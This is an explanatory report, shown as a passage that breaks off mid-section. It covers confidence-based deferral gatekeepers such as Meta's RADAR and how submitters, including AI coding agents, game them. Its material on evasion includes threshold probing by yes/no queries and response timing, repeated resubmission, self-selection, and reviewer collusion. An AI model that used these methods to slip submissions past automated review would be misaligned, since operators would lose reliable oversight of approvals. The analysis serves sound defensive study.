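# Confidence-based deferral when submitters adapt to the AI gatekeeper

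## What is confidence-based deferral, and how can submitters adapt to it?

Confidence-based deferral divides review work between a machine-learning model and people. The model, called the gatekeeper, decides the submissions it is confident about and passes the others to human reviewers. A submission can be a code change, an insurance claim, a loan application or an exam answer (Texas marks written answers in its state school tests in a similar way). The submitter is the person, firm or AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that sends the submission and gains if it passes.

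Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea to work from 1970 on classifiers that can abstain, that is, give no decision on an input. Such a system has a predictor, which proposes an answer, and a rejector, which withholds the answer when it is likely to be wrong. "Reject" refers to the model's answer, so rejecting a prediction does not decide whether the submission is accepted. In deferral, the system abstains and passes the input to a human reviewer.

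In confidence-based deferral, the model judges whether each submission should pass and attaches a confidence, a score for how likely that judgement is to be right. If the model judges the submission good and its confidence exceeds an approval threshold the operator set in advance, the submission passes without human review. Everything else joins a queue for people to decide. Some gatekeepers also reject submissions on their own, but one that never does is simpler to think about because the only mistake it can make is to approve something bad.

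Suppose such a gatekeeper receives 10,000 submissions, 1,000 of which are bad, meaning that a careful reviewer with enough time would reject them. The gatekeeper approves 7,000 and defers 3,000.

| | Approved automatically | Deferred to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6,965 | 2,035 | 9,000 |
| Bad | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |
| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

Each of the 35 is a false approval. Coverage, the share of submissions decided without a human, is 70%. Selective risk, the error rate among those submissions, is 35 out of 7,000, or 0.5%. That rate depends heavily on the denominator, since the same 35 are 3.5% of all bad submissions. Almost a third of the reviewers' queue is bad, compared with a tenth of all submissions.

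The operator knows about the 35 only from a test on submissions whose right answers it already had. Once the gatekeeper is running, nobody reads the 7,000. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models deferral with this limitation, in which the system gets human feedback only on the cases it defers, and gets it late. To check the rest, an operator needs random audits, in which people review automatically approved submissions chosen without regard to the gatekeeper's confidence.

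### Why operators use it, and what "safe" means

The main reason is that there are too few reviewers for the number of submissions. Meta, the owner of Facebook, runs a large gatekeeper of this type on its own code, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Over one year, the number of code changes per developer rose by 51%, with AI agents accounting for more than 80% of the rise, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

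Meta's system, RADAR, applies several checks in sequence. One model scores how likely a change is to cause a harmful outcome, chiefly an incident in production. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify, while the safest 50% qualify from some automated sources with a good record. A language model then reads the change, and it must report confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and no sign of risk. A change that fails any check goes to a person. When Adams and colleagues wrote, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them in the codebase. Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the incident rate was a fiftieth of the rate for other changes. Some of that gap would exist under any reviewer, because RADAR takes only changes that already look low-risk. Adams and colleagues warn that the mix of eligible changes may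 shift over time, but their threats to validity don't include submitters learning what RADAR passes.

Meta is not the only company under this pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of merged code changes per engineer. After ten months, the company had nearly reached that target. The load on each reviewer had doubled, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, so neither measure showed any damage from the thinner review. People disagree about how to handle the load. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that treats human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people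 accountable at every step. The company StrongDM even instructs its coding agents that humans must not review code. Deferral is a compromise between the two camps, and its appeal depends on the claim that it is safe.

A deferral scheme is safe if, after submitters have adapted to the gatekeeper, the rate of false approvals stays below a stated limit and the operator can handle the human workload. This rate, called the selective risk, is 0.5% in the example. It would exceed a limit of 1% if only 36 of the 965 deferred bad submissions, fewer than one in 25, were automatically approved instead, because 71 of the 7,036 automatic approvals would then be false.

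The clause about adaptation is needed because the 0.5% comes from submitters who had no reason to target this gatekeeper. The clause about workload is needed because any operator can eliminate false approvals by deferring all 10,000 submissions, which leaves the gatekeeper with nothing to decide. Workload also matters because tired reviewers may approve bad submissions. These don't count as false approvals, since a person approved them, but the harm is the same. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* includes the queue in the optimisation problem and penalises each expert review and each case left waiting.

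### Four ways to adapt

Submitters can alter the submission, try again, choose whether to submit at all, or influence who reviews it.

The most obvious way for submitters to adapt is to alter the submission. Spammers reword their messages to get past mail filters, and job seekers add terms to their CVs that screening programs score highly. In the running example, the submitters of the 965 bad submissions in the queue have the most to gain, and they only need to raise a score past a threshold.

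Resubmitting works even for a submitter who doesn't know what the model looks for. In the example, a bad submission has a 3.5% chance of automatic approval. If every new version independently had the same chance, a submitter who sent 20 versions would have a 51% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and a deterministic gatekeeper gives identical files the same score, so the submitter has to change something each time. RADAR partly prevents this by making human-written changes ineligible for automatic review once they have been rejected.

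Submitters can greatly increase the error rate just by choosing whether to submit, without changing any single submission. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a stylised drug regulator. A clinical trial costs $10 million, and the regulator's test approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million by applying, so it stays away. If approval is worth $1 billion and the test stays the same, the company expects to gain $40 million, so it applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective.

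The approval standard also affects who applies. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, also let companies choose the size of their trials, and prove that the lowest quality at which applying is worthwhile falls as the regulator loosens its standard. Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, study applicants who weigh their chance of passing against the cost of applying. They find that, under mild conditions, the learned classifier can determine whether anyone from a given group applies. A loose threshold therefore attracts weaker applicants in addition to causing more errors on the existing intake.

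If another 1,000 bad submissions arrive in the running example, no better disguised than the first 1,000, the gatekeeper approves 35 of them and defers 965. Selective risk doubles to just under 1%, and the human queue grows by about a third, from 3,000 to 3,965.

Submitters can also benefit from influencing who reviews the cases that people decide. The best-documented examples come from academic peer review. Some AI conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review, and *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) describes collusion rings whose members bid for one another's papers and then praise them regardless of quality. Abolishing bids would not end the problem, because work summarised in *CABAL* (2026), a simulation study of collusive bidding, found that colluders can also exploit the software that matches papers to reviewers by their text.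 Other researchers have proposed assigning reviewers partly at random as a defence. An operator that monitors only its selective risk will miss this kind of adaptation, because a person rather than the AI accepts the bad submission.

### Gaming, improvement and Goodhart's law

Not every adaptation is a problem. Submitters can game the system by changing a submission to raise its score without making it better, or they can improve the submission, whether or not its score rises. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the example of a software company that filters job applicants with a classifier. An applicant who polishes a CV and gets a higher score without becoming more skilled is gaming the classifier. One who spends that time contributing to open-source projects and becomes a better engineer is improving.

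The second half of that example assumes that contributing to open-source projects makes people skilled. Skilled people may instead contribute more, in which case an applicant who piles up contributions is gaming too. The data on past applicants can look the same either way, so the operator cannot tell from a correlation which explanation is right. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier that reliably encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause quality. Gaming in this sense need not be dishonest or break any rule, and a good submission can be gamed as well as a bad one. Gaming endangers the safety limit only when it gets bad submissions over the threshold.

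The worry is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home predicts success at school, so an admissions model could use it. Once parents know this, they can buy books that nobody reads, and the number of books stops predicting success.

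*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms that are usually grouped under that name. Some occur without an adversary. For example, selecting the highest scorers always includes some cases that scored high by luck, so a gatekeeper makes some false approvals even before anyone adapts to it. In the adversarial variant, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the measure to stop tracking the regulator's goal, as a submitter does by gaming an approval threshold.

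Is the collapse inevitable? Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give reasons to doubt it. They write the measure M as the sum of the true goal G and a discrepancy ξ, and ask what happens to the average of G among cases where M exceeds a very high bar m. If G and ξ follow bell curves and are independent, with variances a and b and a larger than b, that average grows roughly as

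a / (a + b) × m.

With variances of 4 and 1, raising the approval threshold by one point still raises average real quality by about 0.8 of a point, even though the correlation between measure and goal above the threshold shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. The strong case arises in an example where extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme quality and tend to go with poor quality, so the average of G falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. An operator that responds to gaming by raising the threshold is assuming something like the benign case. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave out adversaries who deliberately target the measure, so their result offers little reassurance to a gatekeeper that faces them.

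### Three kinds of submitter

An operator's options depend on who is adapting. Many submitters give something up when they change their inputs, so they make the change only if approval is worth more to them than what they lose. A spammer can get past a filter by deleting the link to malware, but then earns nothing from the message. Strategic classification is the theory of such submitters, and its remedies rely on making the change not worthwhile for those with bad submissions.

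Other submitters can craft any input they like at almost no expense, for example by running a program that adjusts a file until the model makes a mistake. Hendrickx and colleagues list inputs built to mislead a classifier as one reason new data may look unlike the training data. A model can abstain on data that looks unfamiliar, but a crafted input may not look unfamiliar.

Some honest submitters have a good submission and change it only to avoid the delay of human review. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) include them in the model in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, which they believe is the first to combine abstention with strategic submitters. Suppose quality is spread evenly from −2 to 2, and anything above 0 is good. The classifier approves scores of 1 or more and abstains between −1 and 1. If it is worthwhile for submitters to raise their score by up to 1 point, everyone with a quality between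 0 and 1 moves up to exactly 1, and nobody with a bad submission does the same. A quarter of all submitters have then changed their submissions without causing any false approvals. If changes become easier, so that raising a score by 1.5 points is worthwhile, submitters with a quality between −0.5 and 0 also move up to 1. Their submissions are bad and make up an eighth of the total, but they get the same score as the honest ones.

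## What does deferral guarantee when submitters do not adapt?

As long as submissions keep coming from the population on which the operator tested the gatekeeper, the operator can set the approval threshold so that selective risk stays below a limit, and can state how sure it is of that. Every version of this guarantee has a step that assumes the population is stable, and that step fails when submitters game the gatekeeper.

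### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, a right one costs nothing and abstaining costs c. Let p be the probability that the model's preferred verdict on a submission is right. Deciding costs 1 − p on average, since that is how often the verdict is wrong, while abstaining costs c whatever the truth is. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

1 − p > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, which Chow (1970) presented in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* as the best possible way to trade errors against abstentions. If a wrong decision is a hundred times as bad as a human review, c is 0.01 and the model should decide only when its decision has at least a 99% probability of being right. A gatekeeper that never rejects on its own uses only the approval half of the rule. It approves submissions that have at least a 1 − c probability of being good and defers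 the rest.

Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, give the rule for any number of classes and note that the model should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining, c, is too high. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least one half, so the model should never abstain if c is above one half.

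Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the abstention rate, without checking any answers. Suppose raising the threshold from 98.9% to 99% removes 500 submissions from the approved pile. Each had roughly a 1% chance of being wrong, so this removes about five errors. Adding up such steps over all thresholds gives the total error rate.

That sum is correct only if p is the true probability, but an operator has only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Even a perfect estimate depends on the population. When the model gives a submission a 99% chance of being good, p is the share of good submissions among all those the model cannot distinguish from it. If more bad submissions join that group, p falls, but the rule keeps using the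 old estimate.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

Chow's rule requires someone to quantify how bad an error is relative to a review. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) points out that this is often hard, for instance when a self-driving car has to hand control back to its driver. The alternative is to constrain either coverage or the error rate and optimise the other. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana et al., 2025) separates methods that fix a minimum coverage and minimise the error rate from methods that fix a maximum error rate and decide as many cases as possible. An operator with a safety limit needs the second kind, because fixing coverage at, say, 70% puts no limit on selective risk.

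The standard definitions come from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Let f(x) be the model's verdict on submission x, and let g(x) be 1 if the system decides and 0 if it abstains. Then

coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)].

Y is the right answer, and ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. E is an average over P, the probability distribution of submissions. In the running example, the fraction is 0.0035 / 0.7, or 0.5%, as before.

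Nobody observes P directly, so the operator has to estimate selective risk from held-out data, meaning labelled submissions that played no part in training the model. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure sorts these by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. Suppose n submissions lie above it and the model is wrong on e of them. The true error rate could be higher than e/n, because the sample may have been a lucky one. The procedure therefore computes an upper limit b, the error rate at which so few mistakes would turn up only with a small probability δ′:

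Σ (j = 0 to e) C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ′.

If b is below the target, the procedure tries a lower threshold. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each try halves the remaining range, so the search takes 14 tries with 10,000 held-out submissions. The operator chooses a total probability of failure δ and divides it equally among the tries, so δ′ is δ/14. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selective risk at the final threshold is below the b for that threshold.

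Suppose the 35 false approvals in the running example come from a held-out test of 10,000 submissions, and the operator accepts a δ of 0.1%. Then b is about 0.9%, so the operator can be 99.9% sure that the gatekeeper meets a limit of 1%, as long as nothing about the submissions changes.

The procedure works well on data that meet its conditions. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it with the same δ on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With a target of 1%, the classifier decided 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it decided 96% and got 4.9% wrong. The guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are poor, because the procedure measures errors instead of relying on the scores, but the operator then loses coverage or has to accept a bound well above its target.

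Operators who skip the upper limit b are much more likely to exceed their error limit. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested the common shortcut of taking the loosest threshold whose observed error rate is below the limit, which tends to pick a threshold that looks good by luck. With 200 labelled examples and a 5% error limit, the shortcut exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of simulated trials, while thresholds with a proper bound never did. The bound needs enough data, though. By the formula the paper uses, certifying a 1% error limit with 95% confidence at a single preset threshold takes at least 299 approved test submissions with no mistakes.

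The formula for b assumes that held-out submissions above the threshold are independent draws, each with the same chance of being wrong. The operator then applies that chance to future approvals, which is valid only if old and new submissions both come from P. The 99.9% accounts for bad luck in drawing the held-out sample, but not for changes in what submitters do.

Newer work keeps this condition or a slightly weaker one. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. *SIFT* (2026) applies Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure to a detector that checks the written reasoning of AI models, and requires independent, audited examples. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explicitly does not claim robustness to a changed distribution.

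One of El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantees depends only partly on the condition. It assumes that one rule out of a known set always gives the right answer, and that the system decides only when all the rules that fit the training data agree. The correct rule is among them, so the system never makes a mistake, whatever mix of inputs arrives. Only its coverage depends on P, and with linear classifiers, some distributions force the system to abstain on everything. The guarantee also requires that what the model sees determines whether a submission is good. A padded CV can look exactly like a skilled applicant's, and then no rule based on the CV is always right.

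A deferral guarantee can fail when the population changes, even if nobody is trying to make it fail. Zhou and Wang split the same simulated data, drawn from six groups of differing difficulty, in two ways. When they mixed all the groups into both the calibration data (used to set the threshold) and the test data, the certified thresholds exceeded their limits in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, this rose to between 9% and 30%, although the method was supposed to fail at most 10% of the time.

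The failures came from particular groups. In a test on detecting AI-generated images with a 20% limit, the detector almost never accepted fakes from two generators, but its error rate was 23% to 30% on two others. The threshold broke its limit every time the unseen generators included all three of the hardest ones, and never when they included at most one. A certificate for a mixed population applies to an average, which changes when submitters move towards the gatekeeper's weakest area. Zhou and Wang also tried setting the threshold by the hardest calibration group. In the simulation with a 10% limit, this nearly eliminated the failures, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%.

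The same problem occurs with language models. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on easy questions for Qwen gave a 23% error rate on hard ones, against a target of 10%. Setting the threshold on hard questions instead was safe but made the model abstain on nearly all the easy ones too.

### Learning to defer

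Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to abstaining on every submission. That would be reasonable if reviewers were equally accurate on all submissions. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a melanoma-screening model that is bad at spotting a rare type without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model passes possible cases of this type to a doctor, which adds errors if the doctor is even worse at spotting them.

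Madras and colleagues' solution is learning to defer, in which the model learns when to pass a case on by minimising the errors of the whole system, including the human's. Let s be 1 if the system defers a case and 0 if it decides. With M for the model's answer, H for the human's and γ for a fee per review, the loss over all training cases is

L = Σ [ (1 − s) · ℓ(Y, M) + s · (ℓ(Y, H) + γ) ].

If the human's loss is the same number, a, on every case, the second part becomes s · (a + γ), a fixed penalty for each deferral. The formula is then the loss for ordinary abstention with c = a + γ. For example, if reviewers have an expected loss of 0.05 on every kind of submission and each review adds 0.02, then c is 0.07 and the model should decide whenever it is at least 93% sure.

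The threshold varies with the human's loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, without a review fee, the ideal system defers when the human is at least as likely as the model to be right on that kind of input. This can conflict with the safety limit. If the model is 80% sure that a submission is good and reviewers judge only 70% of such cases correctly, the ideal system approves it without review. That reduces total errors, but one in five such approvals is false. The loss does not cap selective risk, so an operator that has promised to keep that risk below 1% needs a separate bound.

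Mozannar and Sontag's main contribution was a way to train such a system reliably. A count of mistakes changes in jumps, and the usual training methods need a smooth quantity that they can reduce in small steps. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the real one. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it perfectly, with no restriction on the form of the model, leads to the same decisions as minimising the real loss. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more class. The model gives a share q to each verdict and to deferral, the shares add up to 1, and the surrogate for one training case is

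−log q(right verdict) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] · log q(defer).

The loss is lowest when each verdict's share is its true probability divided by 1 + r and the share for deferral is r divided by 1 + r, where r is the chance that the human reviewer is right. If a submission is good with probability 0.8 and reviewers judge such submissions correctly 90% of the time, the shares are 0.42 for good, 0.11 for bad and 0.47 for deferral, so the system defers. Because all the shares have the same denominator, the largest always belongs to the choice most likely to be right.

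Consistency matters in practice. Mozannar and Sontag extended the approach of Madras and colleagues to many classes and proved that the resulting loss is not consistent. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with that loss learned never to defer, because the classifier's training loss shrank towards zero while the simulated expert's stayed the same. In another test, with simulated human annotators, a model trained with the new surrogate reached a system accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for a method that estimates the confidence of the model and the human separately. On the images the model decided itself, accuracy was 99.2%, compared with 96.1% for the other method. However, it decided only 52% of the images, compared with 79% for the other method, so some of the gain on those images came from deferring more often.

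Mozannar and Sontag also bound how far a system trained on finite data can fall short of the best one available. Their bound assumes that the training submissions are independent draws from P and that the recorded human decisions are representative of how reviewers will behave on future cases. Submitters who wear reviewers out or steer cases to weaker reviewers would break the second assumption even if their submissions stayed the same.

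Later work deals with gaps in the training theory. Minimising a consistent surrogate gives the ideal decisions when any model is allowed, but in practice training is restricted to a limited class of models. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that several extensions of Mozannar and Sontag's loss to multiple experts lack the stronger guarantee that minimising the surrogate will find a model that makes the system perfect if the class contains one.

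*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose both an expert and what extra information to acquire for that expert. It shows that a natural way of combining the two choices in one loss can select the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. One version of the combined loss ranks experts by twice the square root of the product of their two penalties, which is 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. It therefore selects the second expert, because the first expert's score includes the penalty for an option that nobody would use.

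Montreuil and colleagues prove that their own method avoids this error. For ordinary learning to defer, they also state that if penalties are at most 1 and training gets within 0.0001 of the lowest possible surrogate loss, the penalty for the system's decisions is at most 0.02 above that of the ideal ones. Both figures are averages over a fixed distribution. Better surrogates bring the system closer to the best decisions for the population that supplied the training data, but those decisions may be wrong if submitters change.

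### When 300 bad submissions cross the threshold

Suppose the submitters of 300 of the 965 deferred bad submissions learn how to make their submissions look like approved ones. They alter the submissions without improving them, and nobody else changes anything.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad submissions among approvals | 35 of 7,000 | 335 of 7,300 |
| Selective risk | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Average confidence in approvals | 99.5% | 99.5% |
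| Coverage | 70% | 73% |
| Human queue | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| Bad share of the queue | 32% | 25% |

Only 3% of all submissions have changed, yet selective risk has risen ninefold. The average confidence stays the same because the altered submissions get the same scores as those they imitate. An operator that doesn't check approvals sees more submissions decided automatically, a shorter queue and fewer bad submissions in it, all of which look like improvements. Chow's method of calculating the error rate from the scores would still give 0.5%. The 0.9% certificate is still true of the old population.

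Hendrickx and colleagues give two reasons for a model to abstain. A case may be unfamiliar, or it may be ambiguous because good and bad cases look alike in the training data. Abstaining for these reasons would not catch the altered submissions, because they resemble approved ones and fall in a region where almost every past submission was good.

Recalibrating the model on the old data would not solve the problem. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the decisions to which it gives a confidence of t, exactly a share t are right. In the example, the model's average confidence already matches its accuracy on the old data, at 99.5%, so recalibrating would leave that average unchanged. A larger sample of old submissions would bring the upper limit closer to 0.5%, which is no longer the correct error rate.

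Recalibration also cannot separate the 300 from the honest submissions they resemble, because it gives submissions with the same original score the same new score. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores leaves the accepted cases unchanged at a given coverage. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the most widely used recalibration method made confidence much more accurate but barely improved the choice of which cases to accept. Combining several independently trained models did improve that choice, because it changed the order of the scores.

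Even a better order may not hold when the data change. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a hospital not represented in the training data. As the corruption got worse, abstaining removed mistakes less effectively, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". Unlike these changes, gaming targets the threshold, moving bad submissions directly across it.

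Fresh labels for the approved submissions would reveal the problem. If all 7,300 had similar scores, recalibrating on those labels would lower their confidence to about 95.4%. With a 1% error limit, the gatekeeper would then have to defer nearly all of them, including 6,965 good ones. The operator would know the gatekeeper's error rate but would still need a new way to tell the 300 apart from the rest.

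Some methods allow for a changed population. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) weights each old example by how much more or less common its type has become. This works if the mix of inputs changes but the share of good cases among inputs that look the same does not. For instance, a bank that starts to receive more applications from young people can give its past young applicants more weight. Gaming changes that share, and weights based on appearance cannot correct for this because the old data contain too few bad submissions that look like the new ones.

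*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem more directly. It replaces the fixed distribution with D(λ), the distribution that results when the operator uses threshold λ, and requires the error rate on D(λ) to stay below the limit. The operator starts with a threshold strict enough to be certainly safe, collects data while using it, and then loosens it in steps. The operator takes each step only if the measured error rate, plus an allowance for sampling error and a further allowance of τ times the size of the step, is below the limit.

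The guarantee holds if τ is larger than the rate at which submitters' reactions can change the losses as the threshold moves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this rate is typically unknown and suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the field. Their model also treats the population as determined by the current threshold, so it does not cover submitters who keep learning while the threshold is fixed, as they did in the example. To choose τ sensibly, an operator has to know how much submitters can learn about the gatekeeper and how easily they can act on it.

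## How do submitters find out what the gatekeeper approves?

Submitters can learn a lot from the gatekeeper's ordinary output, even when the operator publishes nothing about the model. They can infer something about where the approval threshold lies from every answer, and the number of answers they can collect is limited only by how many submissions they can send.

### What leaks

The operator cannot avoid revealing the gatekeeper's decision, because submitters have to be told whether their submissions passed. In a fully automatic system, that answer shows which side of the threshold a submission fell on. With deferral, an approval may come from the gatekeeper or a reviewer, but the waiting time shows which. If the gatekeeper answers within seconds and reviewers take a day, an approval after ten seconds means that the confidence was above the threshold, and no answer after a minute means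 that it was not. If the system allows withdrawals, the submitter can then withdraw the submission, change it and resubmit it before any reviewer has opened it.

An operator could delay automatic approvals by a day so that all answers take equally long. That would still save reviewers' time, but submitters would lose the speed that makes automatic approval attractive to them.

Submitters learn more from each answer when it includes feedback as well as a decision. A score shows them the effect of every change, including those too small to turn a no into a yes. Reasons are more useful still, since submitters can learn what to change from a note about a missing test or an implausible income. Reviewers write such notes to help, and they often succeed, because some submitters respond by writing the test.

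Submitters also learn from other people's results. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, give the example of credit scoring, where the formulas are secret but advice on raising one's score is widely available online. In Germany, a campaign asked people to donate their credit data to help reverse-engineer the formula of the credit bureau SCHUFA. Submitters can also learn from old rules. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, mention universities that publish past years' cut-off scores, which applicants use to guess this year's.

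### Learning a rule from yes-or-no answers

How many answers does a submitter need? Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked this out for an attacker who sees only yes or no. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it lets through, may submit any other input, and wants a version that gets through at the lowest cost. The cost measures how far that version departs from the one the attacker would ideally send:

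a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢ*|.

xᵢ is the value of feature i in the version sent, xᵢ* is its value in the ideal version, and aᵢ is how much the submitter loses by changing it by one unit. For a spammer, the ideal version is the message with the best sales pitch, and each altered word weakens it.

Lowd and Meek study linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are continuous quantities such as income, the attacker starts with a blocked input and a passing one, and changes the first to match the second, one feature at a time, until the answer flips. The last feature changed must affect the answer. The attacker finds the boundary almost exactly by repeatedly halving the range of that feature's values in which the answer flips, then steps back a known distance. Next, the attacker changes each of the other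 features in turn until the answer flips again. The smaller the change needed, the larger the feature's weight. The easiest disguise changes only the feature with the most weight relative to the difficulty of changing it.

Halving the search range about ten times locates a boundary to within a thousandth of the original range, so a rule with 20 features takes a few hundred queries. Lowd and Meek prove that the number of queries grows polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, whereas trying all combinations would double the number with every added feature.

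Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs in an email, make the rule harder to reconstruct. Even finding out whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But the attacker doesn't need the whole rule. They can start from a message that passes, undo every unnecessary change, and replace two changes with one wherever the message still passes. If all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker, the result has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

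Lowd and Meek tried this on two spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the attack could add or remove words from a list of 1,000 common English words, it took a median of about 10,000 queries and 12 changes against one filter, and 25,000 queries and 34 changes against the other. The attack could not start in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, because swapping words between the two starting messages did not change the filter's decision.

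*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result from linear rules to classifiers whose passing or blocked inputs form a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), and the number of queries is still polynomial. Other rules are much harder to exploit. If a rule lets through exactly two inputs and the attacker knows only the less desirable one, finding the other takes luck or an exhaustive search. Lowd and Meek also left open how well such attacks work when the classifier's answers are noisy or the operator keeps retraining it.

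A spammer can send 10,000 test messages to their own account for almost nothing. In the running example, an operator would probably notice that many queries, because they would double the gatekeeper's intake, and those it did not approve would go to the reviewers' queue unless the submitter withdrew them first. However, many submitters may need fewer queries, because they would be content with any approval, while Lowd and Meek's attacker is looking for the least burdensome disguise. Submitters can also spread their queries over several accounts or share what they find.

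### Trying again

Resubmitting can also succeed by luck alone, as in the earlier example of 20 versions. If each draft independently has a chance p of automatic approval, the chance that at least one of k drafts gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a gatekeeper is much stricter than the one in the running example and approves only 0.5% of bad drafts. A submitter who sends 100 bad drafts has a 39% chance of at least one approval, and with 139 drafts the chance passes one half. If 1,000 people with bad submissions each send a single draft, about five get an approval. If they each send up to 100 drafts and stop at the first approval, about 394 get one, even though the gatekeeper still approves only 0.5% of the bad drafts it sees.

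In practice, the model tends to judge all drafts of a submission the same way, so the chance of success depends on how the 0.5% is spread over the bad submissions.

| How often drafts of a bad submission pass | Average chance per draft | Chance after 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the time for every submission | 0.5% | 39% |
| 1% of the time for half of them, never for the rest | 0.5% | 32% |
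| 10% of the time for one in 20, never for the rest | 0.5% | 5% |
| Always for one in 200, never for the rest | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Correlated errors lower the average chance of success, but they offer less protection than that average suggests. In the third row, someone with one of the vulnerable submissions needs only ten drafts on average. Failures also become informative, because after 50 of them a submitter can be almost certain that the approach will never work and switch to a very different one. Once somebody finds the type of submission that passes one time in ten, others can start from it. The table assumes that submitters neither switch approaches nor build on each other's successes.

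An operator can cap the number of drafts if it can recognise a redraft as the same submission. If the gatekeeper's scores vary from run to run, as a language model's can, resubmitting an unchanged file may be enough to get it approved.

### Loan officers and a moving cut-off

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, found a detailed record of repeated attempts to get loans approved at a large European bank. The bank rated consumer loan applications from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using an external credit score, the customer's age and other personal data, their history with the bank, and their income, expenses, assets and debts. A loan officer typed in the data, and the system rejected any application that rated worse than a cut-off. The officer could not overrule a rejection but could change the data and request a new rating.

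The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application. One little-used risk-management system stored every attempt, which officers generally did not know. It held 442,255 attempts for 242,011 applications from May 2008 to June 2010, an average of 1.83 per application.

The submitters were the officers rather than the customers. Their bonus, worth up to 25% of their fixed salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether customers repaid. The average fee for a successful application was about 20 times what an officer gained from a rating one notch better, so officers' main incentive was to reach the cut-off.

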